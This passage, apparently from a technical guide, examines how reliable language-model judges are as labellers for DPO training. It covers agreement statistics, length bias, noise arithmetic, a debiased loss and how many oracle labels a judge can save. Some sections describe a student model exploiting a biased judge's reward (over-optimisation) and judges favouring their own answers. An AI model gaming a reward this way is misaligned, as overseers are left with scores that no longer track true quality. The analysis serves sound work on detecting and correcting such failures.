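$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

With c = 0.5, 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5.

The adjustment is larger when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *ComplexIF* (2026), an instruction-following benchmark, judges decide whether a response meets each of several requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of items. But each judge passed about 90% of items, so they would agree on about 85% by chance, and kappa is only 0.64. Both judges are models, so even a perfect kappa would not show that their verdicts were correct.

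Easy pairs also inflate the agreement rate. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B, an open judge, was right on 96.6% of ordinary chat pairs and 83.3% of difficult ones in RewardBench, an older test of 2,985 pairs. This judge would score 95% on a test with nine easy pairs for every hard one, and 90% on an even mix. Two samples from the same student tend to be close in quality, so a developer who plans to train on such pairs should measure agreement on them rather than on a public benchmark.

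Agreement about which models are best is even weaker evidence. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had three small judges grade three models' answers to 615 questions. All three judges ranked the models in the same order overall, but their rankings were identical on only 35% of the questions. Averaging over hundreds of verdicts can hide such disagreements, but they matter for DPO because each pair gets its own label.

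### How often people agree with each other

Human labels are noisy, so the fairest test compares model–human agreement with human–human agreement on the same data. Rafailov et al. (2023) measured both for summaries, with GPT-4 as the model. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured both for research proposals in *TASTE*, where Claude Fable 5 was the best of the models they tested.

| What the raters compared | Two humans | Model and human |
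|---|---|---|
| Summaries from two strong systems (2023) | 65% | 67–70% |
| Summaries, one system plainly worse (2023) | 87% | 85–86% |
| AI safety research proposals (2026) | 77% | 60% |

It may seem odd that GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other. Suppose each rater independently picks the better summary with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

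$$h = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

For h = 65%, q is about 77%, so even a perfect judge would match a single rater only 77% of the time. On the same assumption, GPT-4's 67–70% would mean it was right 81–87% of the time, more often than one person. The assumption of independence is generous, though, because any mistakes that people and models share, such as favoring a confident tone, count as agreement.

Noise in the reference labels can explain only a small part of the gap for the models in the bottom row. If those labels are as noisy as the other researchers' opinions, the same arithmetic gives Fable 5 an accuracy of about 64%, compared with its measured 60%.

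### Accuracy by type of task

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. In most categories, the judge has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. DPO needs choices between two responses, so the table also converts each score to its two-response equivalent. If the three bad responses are equally bad and the Bradley-Terry model holds, a judge that picks correctly from four with probability *a* picks correctly from two with probability 3*a* / (1 + 2*a*).

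| Task | Claude Opus 4, one of four | As pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of four | As pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 82.7% | 93% | 75.5% | 90% |
| Mathematics | 74.9% | 90% | 89.8% | 96% |
| Safety (when to refuse or comply) | 89.5% | 96% | 88.1% | 96% |
| Answering the question asked | 86.2% | 95% | 80.5% | 93% |
| Precise instructions | 41.9% | 68% | 61.9% | 83% |

The converted figures are probably a little high because the formula treats every question in a category as equally difficult. The factual labels are also partly circular, since Malik and colleagues accepted a response as accurate or inaccurate when two language models both classified it that way.

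The lowest scores are for instructions such as answering without the letter "u", which a few lines of code can check instead. For other tasks, a dedicated reward model can be a better labeller than a large general model. Skywork-Reward-V2, a dedicated reward model with only 8 billion parameters, had the highest average on the benchmark at 84.1, compared with 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5 for Claude Opus 4.

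RewardBench 2 has no category for code. In the older RewardBench, code makes up most of the reasoning category, but RISE-Judge scored 98.8% in that category, which leaves almost no room to tell good judges apart. JudgeBench is harder, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing in the original 2024 tests. According to *BiasScope* (2026), JudgeBench has 620 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one.

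Newer judges have been tested on tasks that earlier ones could hardly attempt, such as grading mathematical proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared judges with human graders on 200 written proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human pass or fail decision 84.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B 87.5%. These differences are within the margin of error, but Opus cost about 100 times as much as GPT-OSS. The frontier models were better at ranking proofs by quality. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.72 with the human scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheaper judges. Most attempts at a hard problem fail, so DPO often needs this ranking to choose between two failed proofs.

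A model that writes well is not always a good judge. *RankJudge* (2026) rates judges on pairs of multi-turn conversations using Elo, the rating system from chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1867. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1510, behind the much cheaper Gemma 4 31B with 1695. Opus wrote 549 tokens per comparison, against Gemini's 1,723, which may partly explain its lower rating. But longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better verdicts, since many middling judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens.

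Model judges can come close to matching experts in a specialised field such as law. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), model judges graded research answers item by item against a rubric. Kappa with the experts' majority verdict was 0.715 for GPT-5.4 and 0.726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of items and the experts passed 67.7%, so its kappa corresponds to raw agreement of about 87%. GPT-5.4's kappa was still 0.705 after leaving out the questions on which nearly every verdict was the same, so easy questions don't explain the result.

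Improving a judge for one task can also lower its accuracy on another, and an overall average could easily hide the loss. *VERA* (2026) adapted small Qwen3 judges using general preference data, then tested how often they picked the right response on RewardBench 2's safety questions. Accuracy fell from 81% to 50% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81% to 57% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

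### Length bias and other errors that lean one way

Two judges with the same agreement rate can have very different effects on a student. Take 100 pairs in which the longer response is better in 50 and the shorter one is better in the other 50. Both judges make 20 mistakes:

| | Mistakes when the longer is better | Mistakes when the shorter is better | Pairs in which the longer is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
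| Careless judge | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Length-biased judge | 0 | 20 | 70 |

The careless judge's random errors only weaken the training signal, while the length-biased judge's errors also train the student to write longer responses. In the soft-label formula, randomly reversing a share ε of the labels multiplies the initial gradient on each pair by 1 − 2ε, so 20% random error leaves the gradient pointing in the right direction at 60% of its size.

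In a 2023 summary experiment, Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked simply which summary was better, preferred longer and more repetitive ones than people did. When they added a request for concision, GPT-4's agreement with individual people went from 70% to 67%, a difference small enough to be noise. The original prompt was more biased despite its higher raw agreement. With it, GPT-4 estimated that DPO's summaries won 47% of the time, compared with 54% under the concision prompt and 58% when people judged.

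People often like longer answers too, so a preference for length isn't always a bias. In *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, 305 people compared responses from five versions of a very small model. The metric was how often each version ranked UltraFeedback pairs the same way GPT-4 had. The higher-scoring version's responses were 1.39 times as long as the other version's when people preferred the higher-scoring version, and 1.23 times as long when they preferred the other. In their comments, 181 praised detail and 116 praised brevity.

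The kind of prompt made more difference. People went against the metric in 60% of comparisons that depended on emotional tone, but in 29% of those where the prompt asked for personal advice. The samples are small (the 60% is 24 of 40 comparisons), and they test GPT-4's labels only indirectly, through models trained on them. Still, the results suggest checking agreement separately for each kind of prompt. Length can be checked in a similar way, by splitting the oracle-labelled pairs by whether the oracle chose the longer or the shorter response. The length-biased judge above would agree with the oracle on 100% of one group and 60% of the other.

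Adding a few human labels to the training set does not remove a bias of this kind, as Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, point out. A thousand human labels among 100,000 from a judge barely change the average. Their alternative uses the human labels to estimate the judge's error and subtracts it from the DPO loss. The judge labels the n human-labelled pairs as well. Let z be 1 if the human preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, let ẑ be the judge's label for the same pair, and let m be the student's DPO margin in favour of the first response. The corrected loss then simplifies to

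$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(\hat z_i - z_i)\,m_i$$

The weight w adjusts for human-labelled responses that come from a different source than the judge-labelled ones. Pairs on which the judge and the human agree add nothing to the sum. If the judge wrongly prefers the first response, the extra term lowers that response's margin. Random mistakes in either direction roughly cancel, but if the judge consistently prefers longer responses, the net effect is a push against length. The method requires reliable human labels, and it works best when the two sets of responses are similar, because otherwise a few pairs get very large weights.

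### Where expertise is scarce

Ten AI safety researchers supplied the labels for *TASTE*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, and four researchers scored each one, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Before discussion, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% among post-discussion preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated human agreement on those pairs was 77%.

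So the comparison with models uses the clearest cases. Even on these, Fable 5 matched the labels only 60% of the time when it used the most reasoning, and 48% at low effort. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none was distinguishable from chance. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the models means little. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, so general progress in AI has not obviously carried over to this skill.

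Fable 5's accuracy on DPO pairs may be lower than 60%. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The other 18 are more like DPO pairs, because both proposals answered the same question. If the overall score comes from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about a quarter of those 18 right. Eighteen pairs are very few, but Baig and colleagues found a plausible cause. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. Hiding the question improved accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points.

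A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. That is a reasonable argument against treating the scores as the limit of either group's ability. It is less reassuring to a developer who wants labels, because labelling thousands of pairs usually means spending even less time on each.

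The results may differ from those in law because of the form of the question as much as the field. The legal judges checked answers against rubric items, whereas the safety judges weighed a whole proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. If experts can write down what a good answer must contain, a judge can probably apply their list more reliably than it can match their overall judgment.

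### When the judge disagrees and is right

Some developers prefer a model to paid annotators because it never gets tired and applies the same instructions to every pair. Baig and colleagues' analysis of the researchers' discussions gives this view some support. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A model that disagreed with a label affected by either problem could well be right.

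Models aren't perfectly consistent either. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes how one judge's verdicts vary even when its version is fixed. Consistency is also useful only if the judge applies the right rule. The hasty travel judge would overlook the bag fee on every booking, so it would look very reliable to anyone who tested it by asking twice.

Many disagreements between people involve no mistake. In 23% of the *TASTE* disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. More careful reading won't settle the second kind, so a developer has to decide whose priorities the student should learn and write them into the judge's instructions.

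Experimental results can sometimes settle the first kind. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models on how well they designed and interpreted a series of machine learning experiments, without asking experts to rate the designs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the computing power, although the uncertainty is wide (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Running experiments with feedback is a different skill from choosing between proposals on paper, so this doesn't overturn *TASTE*, but it does show that a model's research judgement can be good by one oracle and poor by another.

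A developer can find out whether the judge or the oracle is usually wrong by asking a second expert to review their disagreements without knowing which label came from which. At 80% agreement, 400 oracle-labelled pairs give a margin of error of about four points and about 80 disagreements to review. The expert should also see a sample of the pairs on which the judge and oracle agreed, because reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal a mistake that both made.

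## Does training on a model's labels work as well as training on oracle labels?

Training on a model's labels can work nearly as well as training on oracle labels if the model's mistakes are mostly random. Random mistakes weaken the preferences that DPO learns without reversing them. Systematic mistakes can reverse a preference, and collecting more labels from the same model won't fix this.

### What wrong labels do to a preference

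Let p be the probability that the oracle prefers the first of two responses, and suppose the judge reverses a share ε of the oracle's labels at random. The judge then favours the first response in two cases: when the oracle favoured it and the judge kept the label, and when the oracle favoured the second and the judge reversed it. The probability that the judge's label favours the first response is therefore

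$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

If an oracle prefers the better of two responses with probability p = 0.9, and the model's labels flip the oracle's with probability ε = 0.35, then the model's labels favour the better response with probability p̃ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = 0.62. Over many similar pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward margin between the two responses equals the log-odds of the labels, log[p̃ / (1 − p̃)]. Training on the model's labels instead of the oracle's therefore lowers the margin that DPO fits from 2.20 to 0.49. The margin is still positive, so the student still learns to favour the better response.

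Subtracting a half from each side of the formula gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). The preference keeps its direction as long as the judge is right more often than wrong, but errors shrink it. With 35% random errors, no margin can exceed log(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62, however clear the true preference is. A pair that the oracle would decide the same way 99 times in 100 has a margin of 0.61, not far above the 0.49 for a pair it would decide the same way nine times in ten.

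A developer can undo some of this shrinkage by lowering β, because the log-ratios of the two responses have to differ by the margin divided by β. A margin of 0.49 with β = 0.022 moves the student about as far as a margin of 2.20 with β = 0.1.

Noise also increases the number of labels needed. For close calls, it multiplies the distance between p̃ and a half by 1 − 2ε but hardly changes the sampling error of each label. Reaching the same precision therefore takes 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 4 times as many at ε = 0.25 and about 11 times as many at ε = 0.35. Eleven labels from a model still usually cost much less than one from a person.

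None of this holds if the errors depend on what is in the responses. Suppose the hasty travel judge is wrong on 70% of the bookings where a bag fee determines which trip is better. On those bookings, ε is 0.7 and a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.34. The student learns to prefer the over-budget trip, even if the judge agrees with the oracle on 80% of all pairs.

If the mistakes all go the same way, a much lower error rate is enough to reverse the preference the student learns. Suppose people prefer the longer of two summaries 40% of the time. A judge always agrees with them when they prefer the longer one, but also picks the longer one in 30% of the pairs where they prefer the shorter. It then favours the longer summary in 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58% of pairs. The judge is right 82% of the time, but on balance the student learns from its labels to write longer summaries.

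| Type of error | Wrong labels | Oracle's preference | Judge's preference | Margin from oracle labels | Margin from judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 0.90 | 0.62 | 2.20 | 0.49 |
| Overlooked bag fees | 70% | 0.90 | 0.34 | 2.20 | −0.66 |
| One-sided length bias | 18% | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.41 | 0.32 |

A hundred times as many labels from the length-biased judge would make the 58% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 40%.

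### The early comparisons with human labels

The best-known result in favour of model labels comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which compared the two kinds of label on the same tasks in 2023. Google's large PaLM 2 model labelled the pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 was the student. The researchers fitted a reward model to each set of labels and then used reinforcement learning, so this wasn't DPO. People who didn't know which model had written which response graded the results:

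| Human raters' verdict | Trained on model labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful reply better than the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Reply harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, raters had no significant preference between the two students' summaries or helpful replies, even though the language model's labels were a worse guide to human preferences. A reward model trained on those labels predicted held-out human comparisons of summaries with 74.2% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for one trained on human labels. For helpfulness, the accuracies were 67.8% and 76.0%.

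Using a weaker judge also made surprisingly little difference. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on 62.7% of its summary labels, compared with 78.0% for the large one. The student's win rate over the starting model was 68% when trained on the small model's labels and 71% when trained on the large one's, a difference that could be chance. The small judge's errors were probably fairly harmless. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, it picked the same position again in 56% of pairs. Averaging the two orders turns these judgments into near-ties, which barely affect the student.

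*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, still cites this work as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) got a less favourable result in *AlpacaFarm*. They collected human and simulated preferences for the same 10,000 instructions and used them to train Meta's LLaMA 7B with PPO. Crowdworkers compared the trained models' answers to 805 other instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The model trained on human labels won 55% of these comparisons, the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the starting model won 44%.

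GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did (65% against 66%), but training on its labels produced only about half the improvement that training on crowdworkers' labels did. One likely reason is that crowdworkers also graded the test, so a student trained on their labels could learn preferences that they share with each other but not with GPT-4. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the five-point difference between them is close to the most that chance could plausibly produce.

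Dubois and colleagues also trained a student on deliberately noisy labels. They combined 13 simulated annotators, made from different models and prompts, and then reversed a quarter of the labels at random. The student's win rate was 43%, no better than the starting model's. By the formula above, 25% random errors should move each preference halfway toward 50% without reversing any. But random errors cancel out reliably only in large datasets, and 10,000 labels are too few. At that error rate, they carry about as much information on close calls as 2,500 clean labels, and a reward model fitted to so little information will have errors of its own that the student can exploit.

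*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, on each of 14 preference datasets, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks by category. The model scored 56.8 before this training, 56.2 after training on AlpacaFarm's human labels, and 56.9 after training on its GPT-4 labels, though the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs. Neither result is strong evidence for either kind of label. Training on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, gave the highest score, 61.0, while the best human-labelled dataset gave 58.1.

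The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the results don't show that GPT-4's labels are better than people's. Such differences can matter a lot, even among human-labelled sets. Training on HelpSteer, which has 9,270 pairs and separate ratings for several qualities, gave a score of 58.0, level with a set of 158,530 pairs that had only overall choices. Training on votes from the public site Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 or lower. Human labels are therefore oracle labels only for the preferences of the people who gave them, on the question they were asked.

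### Tasks with a real oracle

People disagree about taste, which makes human labels an awkward standard, so tasks with a checkable outcome are a cleaner test. In simulated robotics, for example, the simulator can compute a reward from how far a drawer has opened or whether a ball is in the goal. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, replaced this reward with the preferences of a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text. They sampled two images from the robot's attempts and asked the model to describe how well each one met the goal. In a second query, they gave the model its description and asked whether the first image met the goal better, the second did, or there was no discernible difference. They discarded the pairs labelled as having no discernible difference and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the rest.

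The method learned tasks ranging from balancing a pole to folding a cloth, and it worked better than asking the vision-language model to score each image from 0 to 1. It is limited by what the images show. Wang and colleagues assume that an image or a short sequence of images shows whether the task is going well, and in their experiments the model compares single images. One picture of a pole shows its angle but not how fast it is falling, which the simulator computes exactly. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) is closer to DPO because it trains the control policy directly on such preferences.

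For code, there is direct evidence that training on a model's labels can work less well than training on oracle labels. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, split programs into functions, had a model write unit tests for each function, and ran the tests to label each function correct or incorrect. They trained a student model on these labels with KTO, which, unlike DPO, doesn't need pairs. On the harder half of their benchmarks, labelling functions as well as whole programs gave better results than labelling whole programs alone. When they replaced the test results with a language model's verdicts, the student performed worse.

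The judge agreed moderately well with the tests, but it tended to err by marking working functions as failures. A student trained on these labels learns to avoid correct code. The experiment also suggests that, for code, asking a model such as Claude to write tests and then running them is better than asking it for a verdict. This uses the model's knowledge of the problem without relying on its judgment of the code. A model wrote the oracle tests in this experiment, and Nechnech and colleagues kept only those that a known correct solution passed.

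Even executed tests can give conflicting labels. In the data for the smallest student, 1,194 examples passed the dataset's own tests although at least one function failed its individual tests. This can happen when a program contains a bug that the main tests don't reach. Nechnech and colleagues got better results by keeping both labels in these cases than by hiding the function-level ones.

Perfect labels don't guarantee a good model either. A student project at Stanford used a close relative of DPO to train a model with half a billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A program checked that every chosen answer was correct. The trained model solved 62% of test problems, averaged over different numbers of attempts, when a small language model had written the chosen answers. It solved 46% when an exhaustive search program had written them, and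 24% when GPT-4o mini had. The search program's correct answers all looked alike, and its wrong answers differed from them by one operator, so the model could probably tell them apart without learning to solve the puzzle. The test had about 50 problems, so only the large differences mean much. Those differences still fit the results for deliberately constructed pairs, in which correct labels on badly chosen responses did harm.

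### Using a few oracle labels to correct a judge

Most developers can get some oracle labels but not a full set, so the obvious approach is to mix them with the judge's labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, adding model labels to the human labels for summaries brought no improvement. The student trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the student trained on human labels alone, though the difference isn't significant. Adding a few human labels to a large set of model labels barely reduces the judge's bias.

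The debiased DPO loss from Xia and colleagues instead adds a term for the judge's measured error, multiplied by the student's margin. The reason it works is short. Averaged over many similar pairs, the judge's labels give the loss a slope of σ(m) − p̃ with respect to the margin m, so training on them alone settles at the judge's preference p̃. The extra term adds the judge's average error, p̃ − p, to the slope:

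$$\big(\sigma(m) - \tilde p\big) + \big(\tilde p - p\big) = \sigma(m) - p$$

This is zero at the oracle's preference p, whatever the size or direction of the bias. For the length-biased judge, p̃ − p is 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18. Estimating this difference from a hundred oracle labels would give a standard error of about 0.04, which is precise enough to be useful. But a student can change in thousands of ways besides length, and the corrections for all of them have to come from the same hundred labels.

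The term also has a weakness that ordinary DPO lacks. On a pair where the judge and the oracle disagree, it falls at a constant rate as the margin moves towards the oracle's choice. A student that saw those pairs many times could therefore lower its loss indefinitely by memorising them. Xia and colleagues train for a single pass, which should limit the problem.

The experiments tested the method with judges built to have strong, known biases. For film reviews, a sentiment classifier picked the first response whenever the two scores were close. For summaries, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, picked the longer one if the lengths differed by more than about four words. For dialogue, the same model picked a response if it assigned that response a much higher probability than the other. The target labels came from a larger sentiment model for the reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other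 two tasks. The judges agreed with these labels on 63.0% of pairs for reviews, 63.1% for summaries and 67.1% for dialogue.

The table gives the students' win rates in percent, measured against the starting model's reviews for film reviews and against the original datasets' summaries and replies for the other two tasks. "Mixed" and "corrected" both use target labels for 20% of the data.

| Task | Graded by | Starting model | DPO, mixed labels | DPO, corrected | DPO, all target labels |
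|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Target sentiment model | 50.0 | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summaries | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.9 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Summaries | GPT-6 Luna | 48.8 | 71.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Dialogue | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.1 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| Dialogue | GPT-6 Luna | 52.5 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 58.9 |

The results in the mixed column are better than one might expect. For summaries, about 70% of the mixed labels were right, yet they gave the student more than two thirds of the improvement from the full set of target labels. In dialogue, the target labels helped less, and the mixed labels gave a smaller share of that improvement. The correction closed between a quarter and a little over half of the remaining gap, depending on the task and the grader.

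The gap may be smaller than Haiku's grades suggest. Haiku also labelled the data for the last column, so it favoured the student that had learned its own preferences. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training, graded the results, the lead of all-target training over mixed labels on summaries shrank from 9.8 points to 5.2. Neither grader is a person, so the experiment doesn't measure how close any of these students came to human preferences.

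Xia and colleagues trained each student once. Their margins of error, about one point for summaries and two for dialogue, cover the choice of test prompts but not the luck of a training run. The gain in dialogue is small enough that a second run might erase it. The gain in summaries held up at every share of target labels they tried:

| Share of target labels | Number of target labels | Mixed, by Haiku | Corrected, by Haiku | Mixed, by GPT-6 Luna | Corrected, by GPT-6 Luna |
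|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 738 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| 10% | 1,476 | 67.9 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| 20% | 2,953 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| 30% | 4,429 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 74.8 |

The corrected student did about as well with 10% target labels as the student trained with simple mixing did with 30%. The weights that adjust for differences between the two sources of responses contributed little. Setting them all to one lowered the win rate on summaries by about half a point.

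No student in these tables was trained on the target labels alone, without the judge's labels, though that comparison would matter to most developers. With a judge that is right only 63% of the time, such a student might have done just as well. The results for an online method in the same paper suggest this. Correcting the judge's bias raised that method's win rate on summaries from 65.6% to 69.8% under Haiku, and adding a further term based only on the target labels raised it to 75.8%. However, the further term also weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the labels may not account for all of the gain.

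### How many oracle labels can a judge save?

There is a limit to how far a judge can stretch a small set of oracle labels, and it is easiest to see for evaluation. Suppose a developer wants to know how often one model beats another, and the true answer is near 50%. The judge labels an unlimited number of pairs, and n oracle labels correct its bias. If a is the agreement rate, the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, and the developer scales the correction in the best way, each oracle label does the work of

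$$\frac{1}{1-(2a-1)^2}$$

labels without a judge. With 65% agreement, this is 1.1, so the judge saves almost nothing. With 80% it is 1.6, and with 90% it is 2.8. The judge needs to agree with the oracle on about 85% of pairs before it halves the number of oracle labels required.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt and cited in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), states in its subtitle that a judge can't be worth more than doubling the number of oracle labels. This limit applies to frontier models. A judge that is far better than the models it grades can pass the 85% mark, but no such judge exists when the newest models are being compared.

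The same limit doesn't directly apply to training, which aims for a better student rather than an unbiased estimate. A slightly biased preference can still improve a student that had none. But the bound that Xia and colleagues prove for their method has a similar form. The part of the error that comes from the oracle labels depends on the judge's disagreement rate divided by the number of those labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces this part of the error as much as doubling the number of oracle labels, so a developer with a poor judge may do better to rewrite the judge's instructions first.

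Training on only a handful of oracle labels is risky. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (Kalisz, Simons and colleagues, 2026), the oracle scored a model's predicted structures for a protein against the known structure. With up to 100 scored structures, DPO did worse than generating the same number and keeping the best tenth. With 1,000, it reached an average score of about 0.71 out of 1, against 0.60 for keeping the best tenth. Although every label was accurate, DPO needed many of them because it had to adjust a large model. This need for many labels is the strongest practical reason to let a judge label most of the data.

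A developer can also choose which pairs get an oracle label. In theory, having people label the hard pairs is more efficient than having them label a random sample. Suppose the judge has high confidence on 80% of pairs and labels 90% of those correctly, but labels only 55% of the rest correctly. Its labels are then 83% accurate. If experts who make no mistakes relabel a random fifth of the data, accuracy rises to 86%. If they relabel the low-confidence fifth instead, it rises to 92%.

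A developer who can't get token probabilities can treat a label as uncertain whenever swapping the order of the responses changes the judge's verdict. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, this happened with 18% of the large PaLM 2 judge's pairs, about the share an expert might be able to review.

The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because all the remaining mistakes are ones the judge made with high confidence, and those are the most likely to share a cause. The hasty travel judge is highly confident about a $540 fare, so it would never send a bag-fee mistake to an expert, and training on the other labels would reverse that preference just as before. Many of the pairs it does send will be close calls in which the two responses are about equally good, so a wrong label would have done little harm.

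A better plan is to split the expert's time between the doubtful pairs and a random sample of the confident ones, which is the only way to find the judge's confident errors. Any correction for bias must then weight the two groups differently. If experts label every doubtful pair but only one in twenty confident ones, each labeled confident pair has to count twenty times as much. Otherwise, the estimated error will mostly reflect the doubtful pairs. Xia and colleagues leave the choice of which pairs to label to future work.

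### When the judge's score rises and the oracle's falls

A biased judge can seem harmless early in training and do damage later. Suppose a student starts with answers that are too short, and x measures how much longer they have become. The true benefit is x − x²/2, which is greatest at x = 1, and the judge's score is the true benefit plus a bonus of 0.6x for length. Both rise until x = 1. Training past that point causes over-optimisation. By x = 1.6, the judge's score has risen from 1.10 to 1.28, while the true benefit has fallen from 0.50 to 0.32.

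In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues used human labels and tracked three methods, including PPO, as each raised the student's score under a reward model. Win rates with human graders rose at first, then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The same rise and fall occurred with noisy simulated labels. They suspect that inconsistent labels were part of the cause, because such labels make the reward model less accurate. On their measure of inconsistency, the human annotators scored 0.35, the noisy simulation 0.43 and GPT-4 with a single prompt 0.10.

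With GPT-4's labels, win rates never fell. GPT-4 was also the grader in that test, so the result may not be due to the consistency of its labels. If GPT-4 favours long answers, it will favour them in both the training data and the final comparison, and the training score and win rate will rise together however bad the answers become for human readers. The researchers call the apparent lack of over-optimisation a false conclusion. Picking the best of 1,024 answers did much better than PPO when GPT-4 judged the results, but PPO was ahead, 55% to 51%, when humans judged them.

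The simulated labels were still useful for comparing methods. Dubois and colleagues ranked training methods and existing models by simulated verdicts and by human ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. A developer might therefore use noisy model labels to choose a training method, then buy better labels for the final run.

A DPO student can still exploit the judge's mistakes, even though DPO has no separate reward model. The factor e^(r/β) in DPO's ideal solution uses the reward implied by the judge's labels, so a smaller β puts more weight on the responses the judge rates highest, including those it rates highly by mistake. Lowering β to make up for random noise therefore also magnifies any bias in the labels, and extra passes over the data can do the same. This may be why Guo and colleagues' offline DPO student got worse late in training.

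The remedy is to keep some oracle labels out of training and use them to decide when to stop. Human labels for Dubois and colleagues' 805-instruction test cost $242 per model and gave a standard error of 1.7 points. A test of that size would catch a five-point drop but probably not a two-point one. For the travel agent, a script can check the price, dates and baggage of every test booking at almost no cost. If the judge's preference for the agent's trips keeps rising while more of those trips go over $600, training has gone on too long.

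## Does the student take on the judge's tastes?

A student takes on some of its judge's tastes, but far fewer when the judge only labels pairs than when it writes the text the student imitates. In SFT on Claude's answers, the student learns Claude's phrasing, layout and habits of caution along with the content, whereas in DPO on pairs of its own answers, it learns only which one Claude preferred. The student can pick up a liking for bullet points, for example, only if one answer in a pair has more of them and Claude tends to pick that one.

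In many preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback, stronger models write the responses, so the student picks up their habits as well as the judge's preferences. The travel agent makes all its own attempts, so it can pick up only the judge's preferences.

### Why judges favour familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own responses higher than their quality deserves. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. If the other seven judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is two places.

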